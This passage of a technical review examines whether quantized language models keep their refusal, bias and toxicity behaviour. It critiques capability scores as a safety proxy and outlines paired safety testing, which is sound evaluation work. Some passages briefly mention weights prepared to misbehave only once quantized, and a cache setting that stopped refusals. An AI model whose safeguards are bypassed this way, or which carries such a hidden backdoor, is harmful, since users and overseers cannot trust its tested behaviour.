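On Google's Gemma-4-31B, the MBTP stereotype rate, based on an independent judge's labels, rose from 27.6% at 4.90 bits to 31.7% at 2.22 bits. That rise is within sampling error for 480 answers per build, the number Ferrara gives for this model's tests. Refusal rates and BBQ scores were again high and steady. Reasoning before answering roughly halved the stereotype rate in Qwen3.6-27B but hardly changed it in Gemma, although these comparisons rely on Qwen3-8B's labels.

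Ferrara attributes the results to narrow margins. Safety training directly rewards refusing harmful requests and picking unbiased options, so those decisions have wide margins, while a decision not to bring up a stereotype has a narrow one. In his model, the noise in a decision doubles with each bit removed, so it is about 5.5 times as large in the 2.79-bit build as in the 5.24-bit build. If noise overturned 16% of a set of close decisions in the larger build, it should overturn about 43% of them in the smaller one.

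The CEB results fit that prediction better than the MBTP results do. The MBTP rise from 23.8% to 26.7% is small for such a large increase in noise. The simplest explanation is that most of the MBTP stereotypes were already in the original model's answers.

### BBQ at five precisions

BBQ scores did not change in Qwen3.6-27B, but they changed a lot in smaller models. In *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) gave 12,148 ambiguous BBQ items to Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and the 3.8-billion-weight Phi-3.5-mini. They tested each model at 16, 8, 6, 4 and 3 bits, with five random seeds per item, for 911,100 answers in total.

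They looked for items on which the original never chose the stereotyped person in five tries and the build did so at least once. The table gives the share of such items that became biased, followed by the change in perplexity from the original:

| Model | 8-bit | 6-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% / −0.2% | 1.3% / +1.5% | 3.4% / +10.5% | 21.1% / +83.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% / +0.1% | 0.9% / +0.4% | 5.6% / +2.8% | 17.7% / +10.2% |
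| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% / +0.1% | 0.3% / +0.4% | 2.2% / +4.0% | 6.0% / +27.5% |

Rath and Maliakkal place the threshold between 4 and 3 bits, where the share of newly biased items grew about three- to sixfold. They tested nothing in between, so this increase may be the steep part of a smooth curve rather than a threshold.

Few of these changes look like the result of chance in sampling. Across all the items that started unbiased, Phi gave the stereotyped answer an average of 19.5% of the time at 3 bits, close to the 21.1% of items that became biased. Phi must therefore have given the stereotyped answer about nine times out of ten on the newly biased items.

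The paper's claim that standard quality metrics miss the damage is too strong. Its abstract reports that perplexity rose by less than 3% at 4 bits for all three models, but the detailed results show this only for Mistral. At 3 bits, perplexity increases of 27.5% and 83.3% would alarm most developers. Within each model, perplexity and new biases also mostly increased together, as the proxy rule requires.

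Perplexity was a poor predictor of bias across models. At 3 bits it rose almost three times as much in Qwen as in Mistral, but Mistral had about three times Qwen's share of newly biased items. Rath and Maliakkal describe the mismatch in Mistral as 173-fold. They seem to have divided 17.7 by 0.102, which mixes a percentage with a fraction. The ratio of 17.7% to 10.2% is 1.7.

A different way of scoring the same answers gives a different result, because a wrong answer on BBQ can name either the stereotyped person or the other one. Rath and Maliakkal give the averages for the stereotyped and undetermined answers, and the rest must have gone to the other person:

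| Answer | 16 bits | 3 bits | Change, points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cannot be determined (correct) | 76.4% | 63.1% | −13.3 |
| Stereotyped person | 17.5% | 24.2% | +6.7 |
| Other person | 6.1% | 12.7% | +6.6 |

BBQ's usual bias score for ambiguous items is the share of stereotyped answers minus the share of opposite ones. On these averages it barely changed, from 11.4 points at 16 bits to 11.5 at 3 bits. The builds guessed more often at 3 bits, but on average their guesses did not lean further towards the stereotype. This fits poorly with Rath and Maliakkal's explanation that compressed models fall back on stereotypes from their early training.

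The extra guessing is still a fault, since a model that names either person as the thief without evidence could do harm. But it's closer to weaker reasoning than to more prejudice, which may be why perplexity also rose.

Several things could explain the contrast with Qwen3.6-27B. That model is much larger, and its original version answered 97% of the ambiguous items correctly, compared with an average of 76% here. Its low-bit files also keep some parts at higher precision. Ferrara adds that BBQ-style items may have been in its training data, so it may recognise the format.

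### Written answers and probability scores

Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, ran tests in several formats on the same builds and measured MMLU alongside them. They used four models with 8 or 14 billion weights and seven quantization settings, including SmoothQuant, which rounds activations as well as weights. These are some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

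| Build | MMLU accuracy | BBQ bias score (0 is best) | RedditBias (50 is best) | Toxic continuations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 63.1% | 3.8 | 73.4 | 88.9% |
| AWQ, 8-bit | 62.0% | 5.7 | 73.3 | 88.2% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 64.8% | 7.0 | 72.9 | 76.6% |
| AWQ, 3-bit | 42.6% | 13.0 | 66.7 | 52.4% |
| SmoothQuant, 4-bit weights, 8-bit activations | 47.5% | 2.3 | 65.7 | 24.8% |

The 4-bit AWQ build scored slightly higher than the original on MMLU, but its BBQ bias score nearly doubled, a statistically significant change. The SmoothQuant build lost almost 16 points on MMLU but improved on all three other tests. A developer following the proxy rule would approve the AWQ build and reject the SmoothQuant one, while a developer who looked only at the BBQ bias score would do the reverse.

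The SmoothQuant build's improvement on RedditBias is probably not real. The test score is the percentage of sentence pairs in which a model gives the stereotyped sentence a higher probability than its opposite. A fair model would score 50 percent, but so would a model that chose at random. Marcuzzi and colleagues found that quantization lowered the probability of both kinds of sentence, and they conclude that the builds had become less certain rather than less prejudiced.

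On tests that require an answer in words, quantization tended to increase bias. In DiscrimEvalGen, the model chooses which of several people should receive some benefit, and the unbiased response is "Prefer not to answer". Stronger quantization made this response less common in all four models. DiscrimEvalGen extends DiscrimEval, which instead uses the probability of a "yes" for each person. On that measure, the effect of quantization was below 2%. DiscrimEvalGen has only 140 prompts, so its results are less precise, but it is closer to how people use a model.

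The toxicity test prompts a model to write hostile text about a social group, and a classifier scores the result. Rates usually fell as compression became heavier, partly because the most damaged versions wrote fewer useful replies. But in Qwen2.5-14B, 4-bit GPTQ cut toxic continuations from 56.5% to 25.6% while MMLU fell by only 0.5 points. Marcuzzi and colleagues judged that replies remained reasonable in quality under GPTQ, so this may be a real improvement that an accuracy score would not have predicted. They removed refusals and empty replies before scoring, so the toxicity rate does not reflect changes in how often a model refused.

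### Plainly harmful and more ambiguous requests

Even among tests of written replies to bad requests, the choice of requests matters. Agnihotri and colleagues used SORRY-Bench, which contains severe violations, and DeceptionBench, whose requests to deceive are often morally grey. A judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, labelled the replies. These are the results for Qwen3-4B and its INT4 build, with 300 prompts per test and intervals calculated as if the two sets of replies were independent:

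| Written replies | Original | INT4 | Change, points | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Deceptive requests fulfilled | 42.67% | 53.67% | +11.0 | +3.0 to +19.0 |
| Harmful requests fulfilled | 14.67% | 19.00% | +4.3 | −1.6 to +10.3 |
| Ordinary requests answered successfully | 66.00% | 57.67% | −8.3 | −16.1 to −0.6 |

Even the rise in deception would narrowly miss statistical significance after a strict correction for the team's 12 comparisons of builds with the original on written replies. The team ran each test once and reports no confidence intervals of its own.

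Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that quantization affects responses to subtle requests more than responses to blatant ones. They see the same pattern in harmless tasks, where the quantized model did worse on real users' often vague requests but kept most of its ability to follow explicit instructions. The original model already fulfilled over two in five of the deceptive requests, so many of its decisions may have been close, which would explain the pattern.

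The likelihood-ranked multiple-choice tests showed no special weakness in safety. The INT4 build's accuracy fell by 3.0 points on BBQ and 5.4 on the moral questions in ETHICS, compared with 4.4 on MMLU and 5.0 on ARC. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA rose by 0.4. The multiple-choice and written results are not exactly comparable, because the team gave the model five worked examples in the written tests and none in the multiple-choice ones.

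A developer who allowed a 5-point loss on MMLU would have approved this build, so only a fairly strict limit would have stopped it. The ARC result is weaker evidence because a 5-point fall on 300 questions is within sampling error.

### Incoherent replies counted as compliance

The judge labeled 77.6% of harmful requests as fulfilled by the INT4 build of the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, but 42.0% of the build's replies were incoherent. When asked for an insult, for example, it kept repeating that it wasn't "insinuating" anyone.

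Agnihotri and colleagues detected such loops by counting every run of three consecutive words or tokens in a reply:

$$R = \frac{N_{\text{total}} - N_{\text{unique}}}{N_{\text{total}}},$$

where $N_{\text{total}}$ is the number of runs and $N_{\text{unique}}$ the number of different ones. They called a reply incoherent if $R$ exceeded 30%. A sentence of ten different words, repeated four times, contains 38 runs but only ten different ones, so $R$ is 74%. The check can miss nonsense that doesn't repeat itself, and it can flag a sensible reply with a repetitive layout.

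The published rates give only a range for the share of replies that were both coherent and harmful, because they don't show how many incoherent replies the judge counted as fulfilling the request. For the INT4 build, the range runs from 35.6% if every incoherent reply counted (77.6 − 42.0) to 58.0% if as few as possible did, in which case every coherent reply was harmful. For the original, the range is 53.6% to 56.7%.

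The change in coherent harmful replies could therefore be anywhere from a 21-point fall to a 4.4-point rise, so usable harmful answers cannot make up most of the reported 20.9-point rise. The build may still have become less likely to refuse, since a garbled attempt to comply isn't a refusal.

A model cannot fall into a loop when a test only ranks answers by likelihood, and the INT4 build's multiple-choice scores stayed fairly close to the original model's.

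### Safety and capability in the same builds

The results below compare each compressed model with its 16-bit original, except for the two open-ended results from Qwen3.6-27B, which compare the 5.24-bit and 2.79-bit versions. Changes are in percentage points unless the table gives another measure.

| Study and build | Safety property | Test format | Did safety move? | Did capability move? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
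| Ferrara, Qwen3.6-27B, 2.79 bits | Refusing harmful requests | Written reply | No, +0.5 | Little: MMLU-Redux −1.3 |
| Ferrara, Qwen3.6-27B, 2.79 bits | Not guessing from stereotypes (BBQ) | Multiple choice | No, +0.2 | Little: MMLU-Redux −1.3 |
| Ferrara, Qwen3.6-27B, 2.79 bits | Not endorsing stereotypes (MBTP) | Open-ended | Uncertain: stereotypes +2.9 | Little: MMLU-Redux −1.8 |
| Ferrara, Qwen3.6-27B, 2.79 bits | Avoiding biased text (CEB) | Open-ended | Worse: biased replies +9.5 | Little: MMLU-Redux −1.8 |
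| Rath and Maliakkal, Phi-3.5-mini, 3-bit | Not guessing from stereotypes (BBQ) | Multiple choice | Worse: 21.1% of unbiased items became biased | Yes: perplexity +83.3% |
| Marcuzzi and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B, AWQ 4-bit | Not guessing from stereotypes (BBQ) | Multiple choice | Worse: bias score +3.2 | No loss: MMLU +1.7 |
| Marcuzzi and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B, AWQ 3-bit | No preference for stereotyped sentences | Sentence probability | Apparently better: score −6.7 | Yes: MMLU −20.5 |
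| Marcuzzi and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B, GPTQ 4-bit | Avoiding toxic text | Written continuation | Better: toxic text −30.9 | Little: MMLU −0.5 |
| Agnihotri and colleagues, Qwen3-4B, INT4 | Refusing to deceive | Written reply | Worse: requests fulfilled +11.0 | Yes: MMLU −4.4 |
| Agnihotri and colleagues, Qwen3-4B, INT4 | Refusing harmful requests | Written reply | Within sampling error: fulfilled +4.3 | Yes: MMLU −4.4 |
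| Agnihotri and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B, INT4 | Refusing harmful requests | Written reply | Uncertain: fulfilled +20.9, many replies incoherent | Yes: programming −32.3 |

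## What a rule based on capability scores must assume

A developer who approves a build because it kept its capability score relies on seven assumptions:

1. The original went through safety tests for the behaviours that matter, and it passed.
2. The file that the developer scored is the file that people run.
3. Among builds of one model, those that lose safety also lose capability.
4. The same link holds in other model families and for other quantization methods.
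5. The developer tolerates so little loss of capability that even the smallest loss of safety that matters would exceed the limit.
6. Nobody prepared the original's weights so that a build would behave differently from it.
7. The build behaves the same in service as it did in the test.

### The original model and the shipped file

A capability score can show, at best, that a build behaves like its original, so the rule must first assume that the original behaves acceptably. At 16 bits, Llama-3.2-3B fulfilled 45.0% of the jailbreak prompts in Kaya's main test, so a build could match it and still fulfil nearly half of them. The original can also be too strict. Qwen2.5-3B refused 26.0% of XSTest's harmless questions before compression. The assumption is often false for small open models' responses to jailbreaks. It is justified when the developer has acceptable test results for the original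 on each behaviour the product depends on.

The second assumption is the easiest to make true. The developer runs the benchmark on the exact file that will ship and publishes its checksum, a short code that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file. The assumption is false whenever a developer uses a score measured on somebody else's build, and third parties often make the 4-bit copies that people download. A format name is not enough to identify the file. Kaya's failed GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-3B used the same 4.5-bit format as a working AWQ build, and a second attempt that kept some layers at 6 bits failed just as badly.

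The sixth assumption holds only when the weights come from a source the developer has good reason to trust, because researchers have shown that someone can prepare weights that behave well at full precision and misbehave once quantized.

### An antiarrhythmic drug trial

The third and fourth assumptions treat capability as what medical researchers call a surrogate endpoint, a measurement used in place of the outcome that matters because it is quicker or cheaper to get. Fleming and DeMets, in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, give tumour shrinkage, cholesterol and blood pressure as examples, and require that a treatment's effect on the surrogate reliably predict its effect on the outcome.

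After a heart attack, people with many extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors therefore expected drugs that suppress the extra beats to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial enrolled patients whose extra beats a drug could suppress, then randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch.

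These patients had all done well on the surrogate before they were randomly assigned, yet the death rate on the drugs was more than twice the rate on placebo. The researchers stopped both drugs early. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (American College of Cardiology, 2010) concludes that suppressing mild or symptomless extra beats after a heart attack does not improve survival and can increase mortality.

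### Prentice's criterion

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, worked out when such a substitution is valid. By his definition, a test for "no difference between the treatments" on the surrogate must also be a valid test for "no difference" on the true outcome. Let $Z$ be the treatment, $S$ the surrogate and $T$ the true outcome. Prentice wrote his conditions for death rates that change over time. Without the time element, the two main ones are

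$$P(T \mid S, Z) = P(T \mid S), \qquad P(T \mid S) \neq P(T).$$

The equation on the left is harder to satisfy. It requires that the treatment give no further information about the outcome once we know the surrogate. The condition on the right requires only that the surrogate carry some information about the outcome.

For compression, $Z$ is the version of the model (original or build), $S$ is its capability score and $T$ is its safety. The probability of a safe outcome for a given version is

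$$P(T \mid Z) = \sum_s P(T \mid S = s, Z)\, P(S = s \mid Z).$$

If compression leaves the scores unchanged, the last factor does not depend on $Z$. If Prentice's first condition also holds, the other factor doesn't either. The probability of a safe outcome is then the same for both versions, as the proxy rule concludes. That conclusion does not follow without the first condition. The second condition matters for inferring a loss of safety from a drop in scores. If it failed, a developer who rejected builds with lower scores would be doing so for reasons unrelated to safety.

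Even a perfect correlation between capability and refusal would not satisfy the first condition. Suppose three compressed builds of a model score 70, 68 and 66 on a benchmark and refuse 75%, 70% and 65% of harmful requests, so that the two measures are perfectly correlated. If the original model scored 70 and refused 90%, the best build has kept the original's benchmark score, but its refusal rate is 15 percentage points lower.

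### Applying the criterion to builds

A surrogate fails when the treatment can affect the outcome in a way the surrogate doesn't capture. One of Prentice's examples is a cancer treatment that acts on the tumour but has life-threatening side effects. Rounding would affect safety in such a way if it changed the opening words of a model's reply to a harmful request but didn't change its exam answers.

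Kadadekar's GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-3B and the 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-7B by Twagirayezu and Mitra both seem to violate the first condition, since each roughly matched its original model on $S$ but refused less often. Neither case is conclusive, because the first involved a change of software and the second has a wide interval.

Kaya's builds also show no consistent relation between likelihood loss and change in compliance. MXFP4 lost the most likelihood and did not make Qwen2.5-3B more compliant, but it cut Llama-3.2-3B's compliance with jailbreaks by 16.0 points, more than the default 4-bit build did. Of the models, Llama-3.2-3B lost the least likelihood at 4 bits but had the largest shift in compliance with jailbreaks.

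The third assumption would be true if rounding could change refusal only by also changing the skills that benchmarks test. It is nearly true for badly damaged builds, such as the 3-bit ones in which Rath and Maliakkal found both higher perplexity and more bias. It is not true in general for builds that still work well.

The fourth assumption is stronger, because a surrogate is valid only for the treatments under comparison. In Prentice's example, blood pressure might be a useful surrogate for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* notes that a marker may meet the criteria for one intervention but not for others.

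How well a preserved capability score indicates safety seems to depend on the quantization method. In Kadadekar's data, every AWQ or GPTQ build that kept its BERTScore was a hidden failure, but he lists no hidden failures among the builds from Q8_0 to Q4_K_M. The change of software may account for part of this difference. Model families differ too. In tests by Kharinaev and colleagues, choosing a 4-bit method by accuracy would have picked the safest one for Mistral-7B but not for Llama-3.1-8B.

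To establish the fourth assumption, researchers would have to measure capability and safety together for each kind of model and method, and find the same link every time. Prentice allows that evidence for one set of treatments may extend to closely related ones, so a good study of Q5_K_M might support some conclusion about Q6_K. But he was "somewhat pessimistic" about surrogates overall. In the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol all differed between the groups, but deaths from heart disease did not show the expected difference. Similarly, a developer who adds more capability benchmarks may still fail to predict safety.

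### How small a loss the score can detect

Even if capability and safety were reliably linked, a developer would still have to decide how much capability loss to tolerate. The fifth assumption holds if someone has measured how much capability is lost alongside a given loss of safety, and if the benchmark can detect a capability loss that small.

A limit on lost likelihood would have to be very strict. Kaya's copy of Llama-3.2-3B with half the rounding error lost only 0.005 nats per token, equivalent to a rise of about 0.5% in perplexity, yet its response to jailbreaks had already shifted. That shift was towards refusal, but a shift of the same size towards compliance could be just as hard to detect from likelihood.

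A limit just below 0.005 nats would have flagged that copy. It would also have rejected every 4-bit build Kaya made with MLX, the library used for most of the study, because each lost at least 0.026 nats. These include the default 4-bit build of Qwen3-4B, which showed no significant shift. Only the 8-bit builds, which lost 0.002 nats or less, would have passed, so a developer with such a limit could skip the likelihood test and require 8 bits.

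Accuracy has a different problem, which is sampling error. If a share $F$ of the answers flips on a test of $N$ questions, and the gains and losses nearly balance, the 95% margin of error for the change in accuracy is about

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{F}{N}}.$$

MedQA has 1,273 questions. With a flip rate of 8%, about what Dutta and colleagues found on MMLU for a 4-bit GPTQ build of Llama-2-7B, the margin of error for a change in score is 1.6 points. The build of Qwen2.5-7B that lost refusals scored only 0.7 points lower on MedQA. A limit strict enough to reject that build would be less than half the margin of error, so it would also reject many undamaged builds by chance. Measuring a loss of 0.7 points to within 0.35 would take about 25,000 questions.

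At 4 bits, then, the fifth assumption is false for the usual tolerance of a point or two.

### Batching and other serving conditions

A server usually processes several people's requests together in a batch. The size of the batch can change the order in which numbers are added, and because computers round after each addition, a different order can give a slightly different total. If two possible next tokens are nearly tied, that difference can change which one the model picks, even when it always picks the most probable one.

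*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) measured how often batching changes a refusal. In a first study of three models with 1 to 3 billion weights, automatic scoring found changed labels on 0.51% of safety prompts and 0.14% of capability prompts. One reviewer read 63 of the changed cases and judged 17 to be real changes in behaviour. Most of the others were refusals in different words. The corrected rate was about 0.16% of replies.

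In a larger study of 15 models, flip rates on safety prompts ranged from 0% to 2.39%, and safety labels changed about as often as capability labels. Of the flips with a clear direction, 159 went from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance. The type of safety training did not predict which models were fragile. The share of replies whose text changed at all was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.909. The flip rates come from automatic scoring without the manual correction, so the true rates are probably lower.

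Kadadekar also tested whether it matters which other requests share the batch. He found no overall effect, but the test could detect only differences of 4.7 points or more, and he could confirm in only 22.1% of cases that the requests had run together. Of the 31 flips with a direction, 28 were towards compliance, which is a reason to repeat the test with more data.

In the one system he examined closely, the flips seem to come from calculations that depend on batch size. He used vLLM, a widely used serving program, to rerun 55 prompts with suspected flips, and 22 labels changed. None changed when he used a setting that makes the calculations independent of batch size. The test covered three small models in one program on one type of processor.

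The seventh assumption is close to true for batching, since a rate of 0.16% is far smaller than the refusal losses in the failed builds. Changing the program can also be harmless. Kaya ran the 16-bit versions of two models in both MLX and llama.cpp, and compliance differed by 2.5 and 0.8 points, neither significant. But both programs received the same tokens, so the comparison leaves out differences in how programs format a conversation.

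Other settings matter more. Someone who downloads an approved file can switch on a 4-bit key-value cache without changing the file. In tests by Xu and colleagues, doing so made Mistral-7B stop refusing many requests it had previously refused. The assumption holds if the tests use the same cache precision, temperature, conversation format and program as the service.

### Where the medical analogy fails

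Medical researchers accept surrogates because the true outcome is often rare or years away, and waiting for it can make a trial unaffordable. A developer, however, can measure refusals the same day. Kadadekar used about 40 hours of graphics-processor time to generate replies for his quality tests. Generating the safety replies took about 35 hours and the main judge's labeling another 15, so the safety tests took roughly one hour for each of his 51 model versions.

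Comparisons are also easier with language models than in clinical trials. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* describes a newer approach to validation, which compares what would happen to the same people under each treatment. Nobody can observe both outcomes in one patient, but a developer can send the same prompt to the original model and the compressed build and read both replies.

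In other respects, the analogy makes the proxy rule look better than it is. Doctors had a biological reason to think that extra heartbeats contributed to sudden death, whereas nobody has proposed that answering exam questions correctly makes a model refuse. Evidence about one build also carries over to the next less well than evidence about one tablet does, because every tablet contains the same drug, while each build has its own rounding error.

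A refusal test is also a proxy. The outcome that matters is harm to people, and a model's refusal rate on AdvBench is a closer proxy for that than its MMLU score, but it still doesn't measure harm directly.

Prentice's standard may also be too strict for practical decisions. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it very high and probably unrealistic, and the SPIRIT-Surrogate guidance describes it as important in concept but of limited use in practice. A capability check could fail the standard and still be worth running if it removed enough unsafe builds.

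### What a weak check does to the risk

Bayes' rule, used earlier to separate the base rate from the benchmark's contribution, also shows how much a weak check would help. If a share $u$ of builds is unsafe, and a capability check catches a share $s$ of those and passes a share $f$ of the safe ones, then

$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{u(1-s)}{u(1-s) + (1-u)f}.$$

This example uses the hypothetical values $u = 0.2$, $s = 0.3$ and $f = 0.9$, though the value of $s$ is near what the published results suggest. The refusal rate, measured by keyword count, fell by more than 10 points in at least 15 of Kadadekar's builds, and a quality check would have stopped five of them.

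Of 1,000 builds, 200 are unsafe and 140 of those pass. Of the 800 safe builds, 720 pass. An approved build therefore has a 16.3% chance of being unsafe (140 of 860), compared with 20% if the developer approved everything. The check also rejects 80 safe builds to stop 60 unsafe ones.

The risk depends heavily on $s$. With $u$ and $f$ unchanged, the results for 1,000 builds are:

| Share of unsafe builds caught | Unsafe builds approved | Risk in an approved build |
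|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 180 | 20.0% |
| 30% | 140 | 16.3% |
| 60% | 80 | 10.0% |
| 81% | 38 | 5.0% |
| 96% | 8 | 1.1% |

At 10%, the check adds nothing, and below that, approved builds would be riskier than builds picked at random.

Running more benchmarks reduces the risk only slowly. Passing a check multiplies the odds that a build is unsafe by $(1-s)/f$, here 0.78. If the checks were independent, it would take seven to bring the risk below 5%, and only 48% of safe builds would pass all seven. Capability benchmarks overlap a great deal, so the real gain would be smaller.

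The same figures show when a safety test is worth its cost, assuming for simplicity that the test finds every unsafe build. With no capability check, one build in five is unsafe, so testing is worthwhile if releasing an unsafe build would cost more than five times as much as the test. After a build has passed the check, the threshold rises to about six times, which would change few developers' decisions.

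### A list of approved formats

The best alternative to direct testing is to approve builds by format instead of capability score. A developer could approve any build in a format with a good safety record, such as GGUF at Q4_K_M or above. None of Kadadekar's 22 builds in those formats changed its refusal rate by more than 2.73 points, according to a model judge's labels. Kaya's results also support this approach. In the settings where the default 4-bit builds had shifted, Q4_K_M changed the rate of harmful replies by −1.2 points in Qwen2.5-3B (95% interval −4.4 to +2.1) and the compliance rate by +2.5 points in Llama-3.2-3B (−0.8 to +6.0).

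If the true failure rate in these formats is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the upper bound

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For 22 builds the bound is 12.7%. (The 15% given earlier comes from a two-sided interval.) *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the shortcut $3/n$, which works for more than 30 cases, to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

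But builds of one model share most of what determines their refusals. If only the six models count as independent, $n$ is 6 and the bound rises to 39%. The right figure is probably between that and the bound for 22 independent builds. With a correlation of 0.5 between builds of the same model, the 22 builds would count as about nine independent ones, and the bound would be about 27%.

The record also has a possible blemish. Kadadekar's deployment summary rejects one Q4_K_M build without naming it. It may be the Llama-3.2-3B build whose loss fell exactly on the 10-point threshold. The bounds depend on whether that build counts as a failure and on where the list stops:

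| Formats on the list | Failures | Bound if all builds are independent | Bound if only models are |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Q8_0 to Q4_K_M | 0 | 13% | 39% |
| Q8_0 to Q4_K_M, counting the rejected build | 1 | 20% | 58% |
| Q8_0 to Q5_K_M | 0 | 17% | 39% |

Kadadekar treats Q5_K_M as the lowest format with no recorded problems, but does not approve it for every case. Limiting the list to Q5_K_M and higher formats excludes the doubtful build but leaves only 16 builds as evidence.

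All these bounds apply only to small models like the six Kaya tested, and to large drops in refusal on single English prompts. They do not cover bias, other languages or a drop in refusal as small as 5 points. The list would also have to specify more than a format name, because Kaya made the Q4_K_M files without an importance matrix and their results may not hold for files made with one.

With no failures, it would take 59 independent models to bring the bound below 5% and 299 to bring it below 1%.

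## Testing the compressed model directly

Dropping the proxy rule and testing safety directly adds little time. Kadadekar's totals average about 2.6 seconds to generate each reply to a safety prompt and another 2.6 seconds for his main judge to label it. For small models like his, sending one prompt to both the original and the compressed build and labelling both replies therefore takes about ten seconds. The total time depends on how many prompts the comparison needs, which depends on how small a loss of safety the developer wants to rule out.

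### Comparing replies to the same prompts

A paired comparison has five steps:

1. Before generating any replies, the developer chooses the prompts, the labelling rule and the largest acceptable loss.
2. The original and the build answer the same prompts in the same program, with the same conversation format, temperature and length limit.
3. A judge labels every reply without knowing which version wrote it.
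4. The developer counts the flips in each direction.
5. A statistical test shows whether the flips favour one direction by more than chance would explain.

Kaya's test of the 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B on 400 jailbreak prompts gives these counts:

| | Build complied | Build did not | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original complied | 126 | 54 | 180 |
| Original did not | 13 | 207 | 220 |
| Total | 139 | 261 | 400 |

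McNemar's test uses only the 67 flips. If rounding had no net effect on compliance, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 54 to 13 would then be

$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{13}\binom{67}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{67} \approx 4.5\times 10^{-7}.$$

The other 333 prompts give no information about the direction of the change.

The labelling rule has to stay fixed because changing it can affect the results more than compression does. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, scored the same GSM8K answers from one 16-bit model using two rules for extracting the final answer. Accuracy was 23.2% with one rule and 56.6% with the other.

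A person can check the judge with fairly little effort by reading all the flips and a sample of the other pairs. For Qwen2.5-3B, Kaya read all 101 flips and 50 of the 461 pairs whose replies the judge had labelled the same. Those 50 mattered because a judge can miss harm in both replies. The judge found harm in 21.1% of this model's replies, while Kaya's labels, weighted to represent all the prompts, gave 38.3%. Reading the flips also lets the checker remove false ones, which were the majority in Kadadekar's batching study.

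### An 8-bit build as a baseline

Some labels flip even when nothing important has changed, so the developer should run the same test on an 8-bit build. For each of two models, Kaya first generated 100 replies twice from the same 16-bit weights and got identical text every time, so the program itself caused no flips. In the 8-bit builds, up to a tenth of the labels then flipped, with no significant net shift. Without the 8-bit baseline, a developer who saw 10% of labels flip in a 4-bit build might mistake ordinary instability for damage.

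The 8-bit (Q8_0) build of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 2.8 percentage points fewer jailbreaks than its original ($p = 0.027$), but the difference was not significant after Kaya corrected for multiple tests.

If the service samples its replies, the developer also needs to run the original twice to see how much the results vary without compression. At a temperature of 0.7, two runs of the original differed on 15.1% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and 18.9% for Llama-3.2-3B. Runs of the original and the 4-bit build differed on 18.1% and 19.4%, only 3.0 and 0.5 points more. Larsen found that the flip rate of uncompressed Llama-3.1-8B rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1.

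A developer who tries several models or prompt sets and finds one large shift should repeat the test on new prompts. The 4-bit build of Qwen3-4B complied with Kaya's first 200 jailbreaks 10.0 percentage points more often than the original did. The difference fell to 3.8 points on the next 400 and was no longer significant after correction.

### Ruling out a loss

A non-significant result does not show that a build is safe, because a small test can miss a large loss. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), a study of video question answering, analyzes a comparison with 200 questions, 35 of which flipped between correct and incorrect. McNemar's test would detect a true difference of 8.3 points only 80% of the time, and smaller differences less often. A refusal test of that size could easily miss a 5-point loss.

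Equivalence testing starts from the opposite assumption, that the shift is at least as large as some margin, and asks whether the data rule this out. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), which compares two classifiers of medical images, uses the standard procedure. It calculates a 90% interval for the difference and declares equivalence only if the whole interval lies inside the margin. With $b$ flips in one direction and $c$ in the other among $n$ prompts, the standard error is

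$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}.$$

Kaya gave Qwen3-4B and its 4-bit build 562 harmful requests, each with the start of a compliant reply already written. The 4-bit build's rate of harmful replies was 1.6 points lower, and its label differed from the original model's on 45 requests, so 27 replies must have changed from harmful to not harmful and 18 the other way. The standard error is 1.19 points, and the 90% interval runs from −3.6 to +0.4. This interval lies within a margin of ±5 points, so the build passes at that margin, but it fails at ±2. Kaya's own labels covered far fewer pairs of replies and gave an interval of −10.8 to +0.3, which is too wide to pass even at ±5.

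A developer mostly needs to rule out a loss and can use a one-sided test. If a share $F$ of the labels flips and the build has no true shift, ruling out a loss of $m$ takes about

$$n = \frac{(z_{0.95}+z_{0.80})^2\,F}{m^2} = \frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\,F}{m^2} \approx \frac{6.18\,F}{m^2}$$

prompts. A build whose true loss is exactly $m$ then has a 5% chance of passing, and a build with no shift has an 80% chance. For $F = 0.18$, about the flip rate in two of Kaya's 4-bit builds, ruling out a 5-point loss takes about 445 prompts and ruling out a 2-point loss about 2,800:

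| Labels that flip | Rule out a 5-point loss | Rule out a 2-point loss | Show a shift within 5 points either way | Show a shift within 2 points either way |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 124 | 773 | 171 | 1,070 |
| 10% | 247 | 1,546 | 343 | 2,141 |
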